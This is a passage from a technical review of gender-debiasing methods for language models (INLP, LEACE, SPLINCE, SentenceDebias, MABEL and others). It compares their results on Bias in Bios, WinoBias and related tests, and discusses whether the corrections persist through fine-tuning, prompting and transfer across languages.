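| R-LACE (task-specific) | 85.04 / 0.115 | not tested |

The main comparison combines results from different experiments, so INLP may not be responsible for all of the almost 14-point drop in accuracy it appears to cause. He et al. fine-tuned BERT and the four task-agnostic models on 206,511 biographies, about half as many as in the original INLP experiment, and took the INLP and R-LACE figures from the R-LACE paper.

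The R-LACE paper tests INLP and R-LACE on both frozen and fine-tuned BERT, and its accuracies make it fairly clear which encoder each row of He and colleagues' main comparison used. INLP's 70.50% is close to its frozen result and far below its fine-tuned result, and R-LACE's 85.04% is only possible with fine-tuning. The main comparison therefore compares INLP on a frozen encoder with a fine-tuned BERT. In He and colleagues' own test against frozen BERT, INLP lowered accuracy by 7.3 points.

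The comparisons in the R-LACE paper itself, by Ravfogel and colleagues, are better controlled:

| | Accuracy (%) | TPR gap | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT | 79.91 | 0.029 | 0.840 |
| with INLP, 50 directions | 71.27 | 0.022 | 0.338 |
| with R-LACE, 1 direction | 79.21 | 0.020 | 0.463 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 84.71 | 0.026 | 0.816 |
| with INLP, 100 directions | 83.74 | 0.021 | 0.579 |
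| with R-LACE, 1 direction | 83.42 | 0.022 | 0.705 |

These gaps are several times smaller than in the other papers, perhaps because they were averaged differently, so only the relative changes are comparable. On frozen BERT, R-LACE reduced the gap slightly more than INLP and lost less than one point of accuracy, while INLP lost almost nine. Most of INLP's accuracy loss there seems to come from the number of directions it deletes, so removing gender doesn't require losing that much accuracy.

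On fine-tuned BERT, INLP lowered accuracy by only one point, but it also removed less gender information. After 100 rounds, a classifier could still recognise gender 62.8% of the time, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. Removing gender more completely doesn't necessarily produce a smaller gap, though. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained BERT adversarially to defeat a gender classifier during fine-tuning, a new classifier could still recognise gender 98% of the time, yet the gap fell to 0.024, close to R-LACE's 0.022.

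Among the task-agnostic methods, SentenceDebias did not change the gap measured after fine-tuning. Context-Debias and MABEL reduced it by 0.007 and 0.012, but BERT's own gap had a standard deviation of about 0.01 over three runs, so these improvements are hard to distinguish from noise. The model may relearn the bias during fine-tuning, but this can't fully explain the SentenceDebias result, because freezing the encoder only reduced the gap from 0.200 to 0.195 and lowered accuracy by four points. More likely, the gender subspace estimated from paired sentences covers little of what the profession classifier uses.

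INLP had a very small root-mean-square gap in the frozen test, but the largest difference in overall accuracy between men and women of any method in that test. Its accuracy was 73.4% for men and 71.1% for women, a difference of 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 points for uncorrected BERT. Overall accuracy, unlike the root-mean-square gap, depends on which professions each gender works in, so a method can reduce one difference while increasing the other.

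Gender labels for the task's own data don't guarantee a smaller gap either. He and colleagues quote a gap of 0.168 for a contrastive method that uses such labels, larger than uncorrected BERT's 0.144, though the quoted figure also comes from a different paper and set-up.

### MABEL removes no direction

MABEL had the best results of the task-agnostic methods, but it retrains the encoder instead of using projection. The training data are about 134,000 sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI, two standard inference datasets. In each pair, the first sentence implies the second, and at least one word is gendered. For each pair, He and colleagues make a copy with the gendered words swapped, so that "a woman plays the guitar" and "a woman makes music" become the same two sentences about a man.

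Write $p$ and $h$ for the vectors of the first and second sentence, and $\hat p$ and $\hat h$ for those of the swapped versions. One part of the training, the contrastive loss, pulls $p$ towards $h$ and away from the other sentences in the batch, and does the same for the swapped pair. Another, the alignment loss, penalises any difference between the two similarities:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \left(\mathrm{sim}(\hat p, \hat h) - \mathrm{sim}(p, h)\right)^2$$

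where sim is cosine similarity. If the sentences about a woman have a similarity of 0.7 and those about a man 0.9, the penalty is 0.04. An optional third part trains the model to fill in hidden words, which preserves its ability to predict text.

MABEL's alignment loss is zero when gender makes no difference to how closely two sentences are related. The vectors for "woman" and "man" can still be far apart, so MABEL doesn't aim for linear guardedness. On SEAT, MABEL did worse than uncorrected BERT, with an average effect of 0.499 compared with 0.354. FairFil did better on SEAT, with an average of 0.188 in He and colleagues' reimplementation, but it only reduced the TPR gap after fine-tuning from 0.144 to 0.142.

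### Inference and pronouns

The task-agnostic methods differ more from one another on two other tests. One is *Bias-NLI*, an inference test about gender and occupations by Dev et al., in which the right answer is always "neutral". He et al. fine-tuned each model on SNLI and measured the average probability it assigned to "neutral".

*WinoBias* tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to. He et al. call a sentence type 1 if this requires knowledge of the world, as in "The developer argued with the designer because he did not like the design", and type 2 if grammar is enough, as in "The secretary called the mover and asked her to come". The pronoun matches the stereotype for the profession in half of the sentences and goes against it in the other half. The bias measure is the difference in F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, between the two halves.

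| | Bias-NLI, fine-tuned | Bias-NLI, frozen | WinoBias type 1 difference | WinoBias type 2 difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, uncorrected | 0.799 | 0.409 | 32.8 | 12.5 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.793 | 0.351 | 31.0 | 11.4 |
| Context-Debias | 0.858 | 0.240 | 26.1 | 9.6 |
| FairFil | 0.829 | 0.348 | 32.4 | 14.0 |
| MABEL | 0.900 | 0.538 | 23.7 | 3.4 |

On WinoBias, MABEL improved mainly on sentences that contradict a stereotype. Its score on these rose from 54.0 to 61.2 for type 1 and from 82.2 to 92.8 for type 2, but type 1 sentences that match a stereotype still scored 23.7 points higher than those that contradict one. Its general ability to resolve references hardly changed. SentenceDebias again stayed close to BERT.

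He et al. suggest that inference requires more understanding of meaning than sorting biographies, so a fine-tuned model depends more on what its encoder had already learned. The frozen results support this only partly. Freezing preserves everything the encoder learned, so if fairer starting weights explained the fine-tuned scores, the frozen ranking should be similar. MABEL stays first, but Context-Debias drops from second to last, and three of the four corrections do worse than BERT. Several of the frozen scores are also close to 0.33, the average for random guessing among three answers, so the frozen ranking isn't very informative.

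Another plausible explanation is that an association weakened before fine-tuning is more likely to return on Bias in Bios than on SNLI. A classifier learns directly from biographies which gender goes with which profession, but it probably learns much less about this from SNLI's short sentences, which come from image captions. Fine-tuning on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession would help to test this explanation.

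MABEL also had an advantage on Bias-NLI because it had already trained on inference data. To check how much this mattered, He and colleagues tested SimCSE, which uses the same kind of sentence pairs without swapping gender. SimCSE gave "neutral" an average probability of 0.830, compared with 0.917 for a version of MABEL trained only on SNLI. So most of MABEL's gain over BERT on this measure came from the gender-balanced training. By the share of pairs answered correctly, however, SimCSE achieved about two thirds of MABEL's gain (0.879 for BERT, 0.951 for SimCSE and 0.983 for MABEL).

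Neither test included a task-specific method, so the comparison between the two families still depends on Bias in Bios.

### Keeping the task information while removing gender

INLP uses task labels to choose its training examples and to refit the classifier. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, use them in the formula for the projection. Their method, SPLINCE, starts from LEACE, which makes the smallest edit that removes the cross-covariance $\Omega$ between the representations and the attribute. SPLINCE also has to leave the cross-covariance with the task label, $\Omega_{\text{task}}$, unchanged:

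$$P\,\Omega = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\Omega_{\text{task}} = \Omega_{\text{task}}$$

The method picks the matrix that changes the representations least among those that satisfy both conditions. The second condition preserves both the direction and size of the task covariance. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that preserving the size alone would generally be a weaker requirement. The two conditions conflict if gender and the task covary with exactly the same direction, because no projection can both delete and preserve a direction.

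Suppose representations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variance one. Gender covaries only with the first, so $\Omega = (0.5, 0)$, while the profession covaries with both, so $\Omega_{\text{task}} = (0.3, 0.4)$. LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero, which reduces the task covariance to $(0, 0.4)$. SPLINCE also discards the original first coordinate but fills its place with a multiple of the second:

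$$(x_1, x_2) \;\to\; (0.75\,x_2,\; x_2)$$

This maps $(0.5, 0)$ to zero and leaves $(0.3, 0.4)$ unchanged. But the result still depends only on $x_2$, as with LEACE, so a linear classifier can compute the same scores from either version.

Holstege and colleagues prove in general that if two projections delete the same directions, linear classifiers refitted after each without regularisation make identical predictions, provided that the best fit is unique. SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE all delete the same directions, so SPLINCE's use of task labels makes no difference to the predictions in this case.

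Regularisation, which penalises large weights, can change this. To produce the score $5x_2$ in the example, a classifier needs a weight vector of length 5 after LEACE but only 4 after SPLINCE, because SPLINCE repeats the useful coordinate. The same penalty therefore suppresses the task information less after SPLINCE.

In one experiment, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to distinguish professors from everyone else and varied the correlation between being a professor and being male. They then projected the last layer and refitted it with regularisation. The stronger the correlation, the further SPLINCE outperformed SAL and LEACE on test data without that correlation. At the strongest setting, where 90% of the men were professors and 90% of the women were not, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the task covariance and SAL only 0.1%. With very weak regularisation, the difference in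 accuracy disappeared, as the proof predicts.

The advantage also disappeared on all 28 professions, where gender and profession are less strongly related. After refitting, accuracy was 81.5% to 81.6% with or without any of the three methods. The TPR gap fell from 14.2 points to 12.9 with SAL, 13.1 with LEACE and 13.3 with SPLINCE.

SPLINCE is more useful when nobody refits the last layer, as is usual with language models. Holstege and colleagues gave three Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured whether "he" or "she" was more likely to come next. Each profession had a stereotype score (high for "plumber", low for "nurse") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). The aim was to remove the influence of the former and keep that of the latter. The table gives the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when each score rises by one unit,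 so 1 means no influence:

| Stereotype / fact | Uncorrected | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 / 15.71 | 0.80 / 5.90 | 0.85 / 12.14 | 0.79 / 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 / 20.20 | 0.84 / 4.81 | 0.88 / 16.32 | 0.81 / 33.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.98 / 19.02 | 0.87 / 3.50 | 0.88 / 7.68 | 0.82 / 13.43 |

All three projections removed the stereotype's influence but slightly overshot, so a male stereotype made "he" a little less likely. SPLINCE kept the most factual information in every model, although it lost almost a third of the factual influence in Llama 3.1. On WinoBias, it improved accuracy more than the other two methods in two of the three models. Its WinoBias performance declined as Holstege and colleagues applied it to more layers of Llama 2 7B, possibly because it had to preserve the covariance with 40 professions simultaneously.

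### Is the annotation worth it?

The papers start from different baselines, so the table shows the change in the TPR gap on Bias in Bios relative to the uncorrected model in each method's own experiment. The LEACE figures were measured after refitting. The fine-tuned LEACE result comes from Holstege and colleagues, who presumably fine-tuned BERT for it, as in their professor experiment.

| | Frozen BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
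|---|---|---|
| INLP | −24% to −66% | −19% |
| R-LACE | −31% | −15% |
| LEACE | −20% | −8% |
| MABEL | −20% | −8% |
| Context-Debias | +7% | −5% |
| SentenceDebias | −3% | 0% |

With a frozen encoder, the task-specific methods have a clear advantage over SentenceDebias, the only task-agnostic projection in the table. INLP reduces bias the most but loses between six and nine points of accuracy, whereas R-LACE reduces it substantially with almost no loss of accuracy. With a fine-tuned encoder, every method reduces bias less, and MABEL matches LEACE without requiring gender labels for the biographies.

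The proof about refitting suggests that, for a linear classifier, attribute labels on the task's own texts matter more than task labels. The attribute labels determine which directions the projection deletes, and therefore what the refitted classifier can still use. One could test this directly by fitting the same method, such as LEACE, once on Wikipedia sentences and once on biographies, and comparing the TPR gaps. He et al. leave the comparison with task-agnostic versions of such methods to future work.

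Bias in Bios also makes annotation look easier than it usually is, because pronouns supply the gender labels automatically. Labels for race or religion can't be obtained this way, and every further task would need its own labels. He et al. suggest using MABEL to correct the encoder and a task-specific method to correct the classifier, but they did not test this combination.

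## Whether the effect survives fine-tuning and prompting

In He and colleagues' comparison, SentenceDebias left the TPR gap of a fine-tuned BERT unchanged, possibly because the model relearned the association during fine-tuning. Whether a model can do this depends on which of its parts fine-tuning still updates after the correction.

### Where the projection sits during training

There are three ways to combine a projection with training for a task:

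- **Frozen encoder:** project the encoder's vectors and train only a classifier on top.
- **Fixed projection:** estimate the projection once, keep it between the encoder and the classifier, and fine-tune both.
- **Re-estimated projection:** fine-tune first, estimate a new projection on the changed encoder, and refit the classifier.

When the encoder is frozen, training a classifier on its representations doesn't restore the information that the projection removed. The classifier can still use the remaining information, which for SentenceDebias was enough to keep the true positive rate (TPR) gap almost unchanged.

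A fixed projection can fail because training can move gender into directions that the projection keeps. Suppose the encoder works with two features: $g$, which is $+1$ for biographies of women and $-1$ for those of men, and $t$, which describes the person's work. At first its output is $(g, t)$, and the projection deletes the first coordinate. The classifier then scores "nurse" as $wt$, with $w$ positive. Fine-tuning can also change the encoder, so write the second coordinate as $t + ag$, with $a = 0$ at the start. If $y$ is 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, and $p$ is the predicted probability, the gradient of the logistic loss is

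$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = w\,\mathbb{E}\left[(p - y)\,g\right]$$

This gradient is zero only if the classifier's errors are unrelated to gender. If most nurses are women and $t$ doesn't identify nurses perfectly, the classifier predicts "nurse" too rarely for women and too often for men. The gradient is then negative, and training increases $a$. Once $a$ reaches 0.5, the surviving coordinate is one unit higher for a woman than for a man with the same $t$. The projection still deletes the first coordinate, but the second now also encodes gender.

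### Re-estimating the subspace after each task

To test SentenceDebias on fine-tuned models, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on a task, estimated the gender subspace again from their matched sentences, and subtracted each new vector's projection onto that subspace. They list the need to repeat the estimation after every fine-tuning as a limitation, and leave open whether any method could avoid it.

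The table gives the average absolute effect over their six SEAT tests for gender, calculated from the individual results:

| BERT version | Before correction | After correction | Tests that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 0.35 | 0.26 | 5 of 6 |
| Fine-tuned on film-review sentiment | 0.29 | 0.21 | 3 of 6 |
| Fine-tuned on grammatical acceptability | 0.18 | 0.22 | 2 of 6 |
| Fine-tuned on question answering | 0.36 | 0.32 | 4 of 6 |

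The correction worked best on the model without fine-tuning. On the fine-tuned grammar model, it made the average score slightly worse. On the fine-tuned question-answering model, the association of male and female terms with science versus art went from −0.087 to 0.716. Re-estimation therefore doesn't reliably restore the original benefit, even on an intrinsic measure. Liang and colleagues did not measure bias in the models' decisions on these tasks.

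Fine-tuning alone halved the average effect for the grammar model and left it about the same for the question-answering model. Liang and colleagues warn that fine-tuning gives no control over which biases change, and that skewed task data may amplify some of them.

Re-estimating the bias subspace after fine-tuning requires only a word list and general text, with no task labels. But it removes much of the convenience of a task-agnostic method, because a developer can no longer correct a model once for everybody. Each user needs access to the fine-tuned encoder and has to re-estimate the subspace and refit the classifier.

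### The bias transfer hypothesis

Correcting a model before fine-tuning relies on an assumption that Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named the *bias transfer hypothesis* in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. The hypothesis is that stereotypes a model learns in pre-training carry over into harmful behaviour on specific tasks after fine-tuning. A weaker version is that the pre-trained model mostly determines the later harms.

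They tested it with RoBERTa on two tasks, predicting occupations from Bias in Bios biographies with names and pronouns removed, and recognising toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They measured downstream bias in the first task as the ratio of women's true positive rate to men's, and in the second as how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that mention one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

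They also measured bias before fine-tuning. For occupations, they compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" in sentences such as "___ is a nurse", adjusted for how probable each pronoun is when the occupation is hidden. For identity terms, they had the model complete sentences about people from each group and scored how negative the completions were.

Before fine-tuning, one study changed the pre-trained model in one of three ways: replacing its weights with random ones, adding noise to its word embeddings, or applying SentenceDebias at various strengths. When the model was then fine-tuned to classify biographies by occupation, none of these changes made much difference to the final disparities. With random weights, the model had almost the same pattern of bias across occupations, although its accuracy was 80.4% instead of 86.3%. With SentenceDebias, it still recognised male surgeons 1.3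 times as often as female ones.

Steed and colleagues varied the strength of SentenceDebias with a multiplier $\gamma$, which turns a component $c$ along a bias direction into $(1-\gamma)c$, so $\gamma = 1$ deletes it. At $\gamma = 50$, the final biases correlated at 0.96 with those of the uncorrected model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the component becomes $-49c$, which keeps the information and lets a later layer undo the change by rescaling. The results near $\gamma = 1$ are more relevant, and downstream bias hardly changed there either.

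On the toxicity task, random weights and noise modestly reduced the typical bias. The largest biases, such as the one against comments containing "gay", did not shrink and in some cases grew.

### What the regression can and cannot establish

Bias before and after fine-tuning did correlate in the ordinary model, at 0.43 for biographies and 0.59 for comments. Steed and colleagues suspected a common cause, because the texts used for pre-training and fine-tuning reflect the same culture. To separate the two influences on the biographies, they estimated

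$$\log \mathrm{TPB}_{m,y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{PRB}_{m,y,s} + \beta_2\,\pi_y + f_s + c_m$$

Here $\mathrm{TPB}$ is the ratio of true positive rates for model version $m$ and occupation $y$, $\mathrm{PRB}$ is the pronoun bias measured with sentence template $s$ before fine-tuning, and $\pi_y$ is women's share of the biographies in that occupation. The terms $f_s$ and $c_m$ account for average differences between templates and between model versions.

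The share of women mattered far more than the pronoun bias. A 10% increase in that share was associated with a 6.5% higher ratio of true positive rates. Reducing the pronoun bias by 0.3, about as much as SentenceDebias did for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5%. For comments, a 10% increase in the prevalence of toxic mentions of a group was associated with 6.3% more false positives, compared with 3.7% for a large increase in the model's initial negativity towards that group.

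The regression is limited as evidence about causes because $\pi_y$ is the same for every version of the model, so $\beta_2$ comes entirely from comparing occupations. Anything else that varies with the share of women, such as how people write about nurses and surgeons, will also affect $\beta_2$. Steed and colleagues checked this by balancing the numbers of men and women in each occupation before fine-tuning. The bias hardly changed, and its correlation with the original pattern was 0.94. They conclude that the proportions are only a proxy for what the model learns from the biographies.

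Their other qualification is that pre-training still matters. When they deleted every comment mentioning an identity term from the fine-tuning data, pre-trained RoBERTa kept nearly the same pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.93). In a model without pre-training, the pattern disappeared (0.09). The pre-trained model classified the single word "gay" as toxic, which they suspect it learned from how people use the word online. Pre-trained associations can therefore affect a fine-tuned model's predictions when the fine-tuning data don't replace them.

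Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this design with BERT and got similar results, including the failure of balancing. They then found the 75 words whose vectors were closest to the pronouns, deleted them from the biographies, and fine-tuned on the remaining text. This reduced the bias of pre-trained BERT in every occupation. A gender direction may be more useful for finding words to remove from the task data than for editing the vectors, at least when the whole model will be fine-tuned. But deleting words this way requires the task's texts, so it isn't task-agnostic.

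### Swapped pronouns and real biographies

In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) object to the pronoun test that Steed and colleagues used. SentenceDebias changes the final vector, from which the model predicts the missing pronoun. Deleting the gender direction there makes "he" and "she" about equally likely, whatever the model associates with the occupation. The low score may therefore overstate how much bias SentenceDebias removed. If the method removed little, the unchanged biographies results would be weaker evidence about transfer. The objection doesn't affect the experiment with random weights, which had no pre-trained bias.

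Tokpo and colleagues ran their own test with larger versions of BERT and ALBERT. They corrected the models with SentenceDebias, Context-Debias or CDA, and then fine-tuned them on 14 occupations from Bias in Bios. Alongside the TPR gap, they measured how much a prediction changes when someone swaps the gendered words and names in a biography. They also fine-tuned on biographies plus copies with those words swapped. These are the results for BERT:

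| Correction | Task data | TPR gap | Change after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| Context-Debias | Original | 0.140 | 0.051 |
| CDA | Original | 0.132 | 0.047 |
| SentenceDebias | Original | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| None | With swapped copies | 0.122 | 0.008 |
| SentenceDebias | With swapped copies | 0.121 | 0.003 |

The margins of error on the TPR gap are 0.02 to 0.03, so none of the differences in it is clear. SentenceDebias did greatly reduce the effect of swapping gender words, including for ALBERT, as one would expect from a method fitted on sentences with such swaps. But real biographies of men and women also differ in many other words, which the classifier can still use.

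SentenceDebias may therefore give a lasting benefit to users who only want predictions to ignore pronouns and names. But adding word-swapped copies to the task data worked about as well, and it needs only a word list, not a projection.

Tokpo and colleagues also trained a probe on vectors of explicitly gendered words and applied it to words such as "nurse" and "engineer". It matched these words to their stereotyped gender 78% of the time for the original BERT and 76% after SentenceDebias. Its confidence, measured as the average distance of its predicted probability from 0.5, fell from 0.20 to 0.02. The projection had made the gender signal much weaker without changing which gender the probe predicted for most words. A layer trained afterwards can amplify the weakened signal by using larger weights.

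### Whether a better score predicts a fairer classifier

If fine-tuning can undo debiasing, a model's bias score beforehand may not predict its later behaviour. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, tested this with seven models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, and with versions debiased using Context-Debias, CDA and dropout. They found weak correlations between three ways of scoring stereotyped sentences and bias in biography classification, sentence similarity and natural language inference.

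They found that corrected models gradually relearned biases during fine-tuning, both from the texts, such as those showing women mostly in certain roles, and from the labels, for instance if annotators rate the same remark differently depending on whom it mentions. A correction fitted on general text can't prevent this, because the model is trained on these texts and labels only afterwards.

Relearning inside the encoder can't explain every weak correlation between intrinsic scores and bias in tasks. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* kept the word vectors frozen and trained only the network above them. It created hundreds of models by reducing or increasing bias in the vectors, and tested them on resolving pronouns in English and on detecting hate speech in English and Spanish. The intrinsic scores still didn't reliably predict bias in the tasks.

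The researchers left out methods that remove a gender subspace because these barely change which words are neighbours. They expected such methods to improve the intrinsic score without affecting the task. That is a reasonable prediction given Gonen and Goldberg's findings, but the study doesn't test it.

Mismatched measures account for part of the disagreement. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison using words taken from the tasks themselves. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that an intrinsic measure correlated strongly with bias in a task when researchers computed both on the same dataset, but explained only 2.5% of the variation when they computed it on a different dataset.

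A single general bias score is therefore a poor predictor of whether a correction will help with an unknown task. A score that uses the task's own words can be informative, but computing it requires knowing the task.

### When mitigation carries over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, provide the main evidence that a correction can survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one labelled task while reducing bias, discarded the classifier, and fine-tuned the encoder on another task with no further mitigation.

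Their method doesn't remove a direction. For hate speech, they used *explanation regularisation*, which penalises the model for relying on certain words. Let $\phi(w, x)$ be the change in the prediction when someone deletes the word $w$ from the text $x$. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{w \,\in\, x \,\cap\, \mathcal{W}} \phi(w, x)^2$$

where $\mathcal{W}$ is a list of group names such as "muslim". The model's vectors can still represent that a sentence mentions Muslims, but training discourages it from using this as a sign of hate. For gender, and as an alternative for dialect, they trained the encoder so that a second classifier could not recover the attribute.

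They measured bias as the differences between groups in false alarms on template sentences. Lower is better in this table:

| | Stormfront posts | Gab posts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned directly | 11.5 | 20.0 |
| Trained first on the other dataset, no mitigation | 8.3 | 14.0 |
| Trained first on the other dataset, with mitigation | 6.9 | 12.2 |
| Mitigation during the final fine-tuning | 3.8 | 4.2 |

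Bias fell by about 40% on both datasets. However, around three quarters of that reduction also occurred without mitigation in the earlier training, so much of the benefit may have come from extra training on hate speech detection. Mitigating bias on the final task worked considerably better.

The results for dialect are stronger evidence of transfer because almost all of the gain, though smaller, came from the mitigation. Jin and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier on ordinary tweets in African-American English, treating all of them as harmless. The classifier was right 78.8% of the time after direct fine-tuning, 79.0% after unmitigated training on a related dataset, and 81.2% after mitigated training.

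Mitigation was less successful when the model moved from biographies to pronoun resolution. The difference between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences was 8.0 points with direct fine-tuning on pronoun resolution, 10.5 after unmitigated training on biographies, and 9.3 after mitigated training on them. Mitigation removed part of the bias added by the biography task, but the model was still more biased than if it had skipped that task.

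Jin and colleagues suggest that the effect can last through fine-tuning because group names had little influence on the mitigated model's predictions, and small changes to the weights barely changed that influence. The model was therefore slow to start relying on those names again. Projection doesn't prevent this reliance from returning, since it deletes a component of the representation without changing how the model's weights respond to training.

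Freezing the mitigated encoder didn't reliably help. It reduced bias on the Gab posts from 12.2 to 7.8, but increased it on the Stormfront posts from 6.9 to 8.2. On the tweets in African-American English, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 64.8%. Jin and colleagues think a frozen encoder gives the classifier fewer useful features, so it relies more on crude associations.

### Changing the input vectors and nothing else

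van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, tested projection without any later training. They trained a small language model of an older type, an LSTM, on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. They then applied INLP to its input embeddings and left all the later layers as they were.

The effect was measured by comparing the model's final vectors for sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" with those for the same sentences about a man and a woman. In an unbiased model, the janitor sentence's vector would be equally close to both. Three rounds of INLP greatly reduced the difference in distance while hardly affecting the model's ability to predict text, but that ability declined from the fourth round on.

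Projection worked well here partly because the model stored gender compactly. A classifier using a single coordinate of the embeddings identified gendered words with about 90% accuracy, compared with 93% for one using all of them. Earlier in training, when gender was more spread out, the same projection was less effective.

In the embeddings, the first round greatly reduced the bias of female-stereotyped occupations but increased that of male-stereotyped ones. The single coordinate mainly identified female words, while information about male words was spread over the other coordinates. Stopping after one round could therefore have introduced a new imbalance.

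This is good evidence that gender information in the input vectors causes bias later in the network. It is weaker evidence about applications, because the similarity test uses the model's own vectors and no trained classifier.

### Prompting

Prompting changes none of a model's weights, so the model cannot relearn anything through training. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) studied how bias carries over to prompted models, using Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. The main test was WinoBias, in which the model must decide which of two occupations a pronoun refers to.

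The measure was the same before and after prompting. For each of 40 occupations, the score was the rate at which the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male, minus the rate when it was female. If a model chooses "nurse" in 30% of sentences with "he" and 70% with "she", the score is −40 points. Before prompting, the model's choice was the option to which it gave the higher probability. Afterwards, it was the model's answer to a multiple-choice question.

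The correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94 in every model, with or without worked examples in the prompt. On BBQ-lite, a question-answering benchmark covering other attributes, the lowest correlations were 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. For Llama 3 8B, correlations stayed at 0.90 or above even with up to 100 examples in the prompt, including examples that contradicted the stereotypes.

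A high correlation means the pattern of bias stays the same, but its size can still change. The average bias of Llama 3 70B fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a simple prompt, though the occupations kept nearly the same order. The design also makes high correlations more likely, because both scores come from the same sentences and weights. *Choose Your Lenses* suggests that a measure computed on other sentences could correlate much less.

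Sivakumar and colleagues mainly tried to reduce bias through prompts, and no approach worked consistently. Asking the question with neutral placeholders first reduced the average bias of Llama 3 8B from 27.8% to 5.7% and the correlation from 0.98 to 0.69, but the correlation stayed at 0.88 or higher in the other three models. They also adjusted a few of the model's attention heads in an exploratory experiment, which partly reduced the bias, but they did not test projection.

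Their results give more reason to correct bias inside the model for prompting than for fine-tuning, but they don't show that projection would correct it. The closest evidence is Holstege and colleagues' experiment with Llama, in which projection without retraining removed the influence of occupational stereotypes on the choice between "he" and "she". But a long prompt can contain clues to gender that were missing from the texts used to fit the projection.

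### What changed after the correction

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies disappears when one compares what the researchers trained after changing the model:

| Study | Correction | Trained afterwards | Effect on later bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Wal and colleagues | INLP on input vectors | Nothing | Large reduction |
| Steed and colleagues | SentenceDebias | Whole model | Almost none |
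| Tokpo and colleagues | SentenceDebias | Whole model | No clear change in TPR gap, much less effect of swapping |
| Kaneko and colleagues | Three methods that retrain the encoder | Whole model | Bias returned during fine-tuning |
| Jin and colleagues | Mitigation on a related labelled task | Whole model | Often a partial reduction |

Further training doesn't always remove existing biases. Sivakumar and colleagues compared Mistral and Falcon before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The weights changed, but the biases before and after tuning had correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. A plausible explanation is that a model learns little from instruction data about which gender goes with which occupation, but learns a lot about it from thousands of biographies. If so, a correction made before instruction tuning might also last, but none of these studies tested this.

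The content of the task data can't fully explain the SentenceDebias result. When Tokpo and colleagues balanced the gendered words in the biographies, SentenceDebias still didn't change the TPR gap, probably because, as with the frozen encoder, its subspace misses most of what causes the gap. Fine-tuning a model after a more thorough projection, such as LEACE fitted to the biographies, would better test how much bias comes back.

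## Transfer to other languages and to decisions by current models

Removing a bias direction can fail, even without further training, if the direction was estimated from texts unlike those the model later receives. A direction estimated from English sentences may miss gender information in French ones, and one estimated from short invented scenarios may miss it in a real CV. Since 2025, several studies have tested whether directions transfer in these ways, without changing the model's weights.

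### Why swapping words is harder outside English

In English, changing one pronoun or noun is often enough to turn a sentence about a man into one about a woman, but in German, "ein alter Lehrer" (an old teacher) becomes "eine alte Lehrerin", and all three words change. A program that swaps only the noun produces "ein alter Lehrerin", which is ungrammatical. Principal component analysis on pairs made this way will produce a direction that captures both gender and grammatical errors.

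Labelling sentences by word list, as task-agnostic INLP does, creates a different problem in German and French, where many sentences will get a gender label even though they are not about a man or a woman. German nouns for objects also have a gender, so "er" (he) can refer to a table and "sie" (she) to a lamp. The German list in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* pairs "er" with "sie" and "sein" (his) with "ihr" (her), but "sie" can also mean "they", and "sein" is also the verb "to be". The French list includes "il", which also appears in "il pleut" (it is raining).

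Grammatical gender can also distort the test. One German pair in the translated CrowS-Pairs benchmark consists of "Gregor war ein erfolgreicher Entrepreneur" and the same sentence with "Magdalena" in place of "Gregor". The article and adjective stay masculine, which is wrong for Magdalena. A model may assign the stereotyped sentence a higher probability simply because it is more grammatical.

### English directions in a shared space

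*Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* tests whether bias directions found in one language work in others, using Aya-expanse-8B. The model's sentence vectors cluster by language even when the sentences mean the same thing, so a bias direction found in English may not match the one in Dutch. The researchers therefore trained an autoencoder to map all the languages into one space and removed the bias in that space.

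The training data were 152,938 sentences from TED talks, each in English, French, German and Dutch. One encoder, shared by all the languages, compresses a sentence's vector to a code of 128 numbers. Each language has its own decoder. For an English sentence and its German translation, the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct both vectors from each sentence's code. This encourages similar codes for translations. To correct a representation, the researchers encode it, apply INLP or SentenceDebias to the code, and decode the result back into the model's original space.

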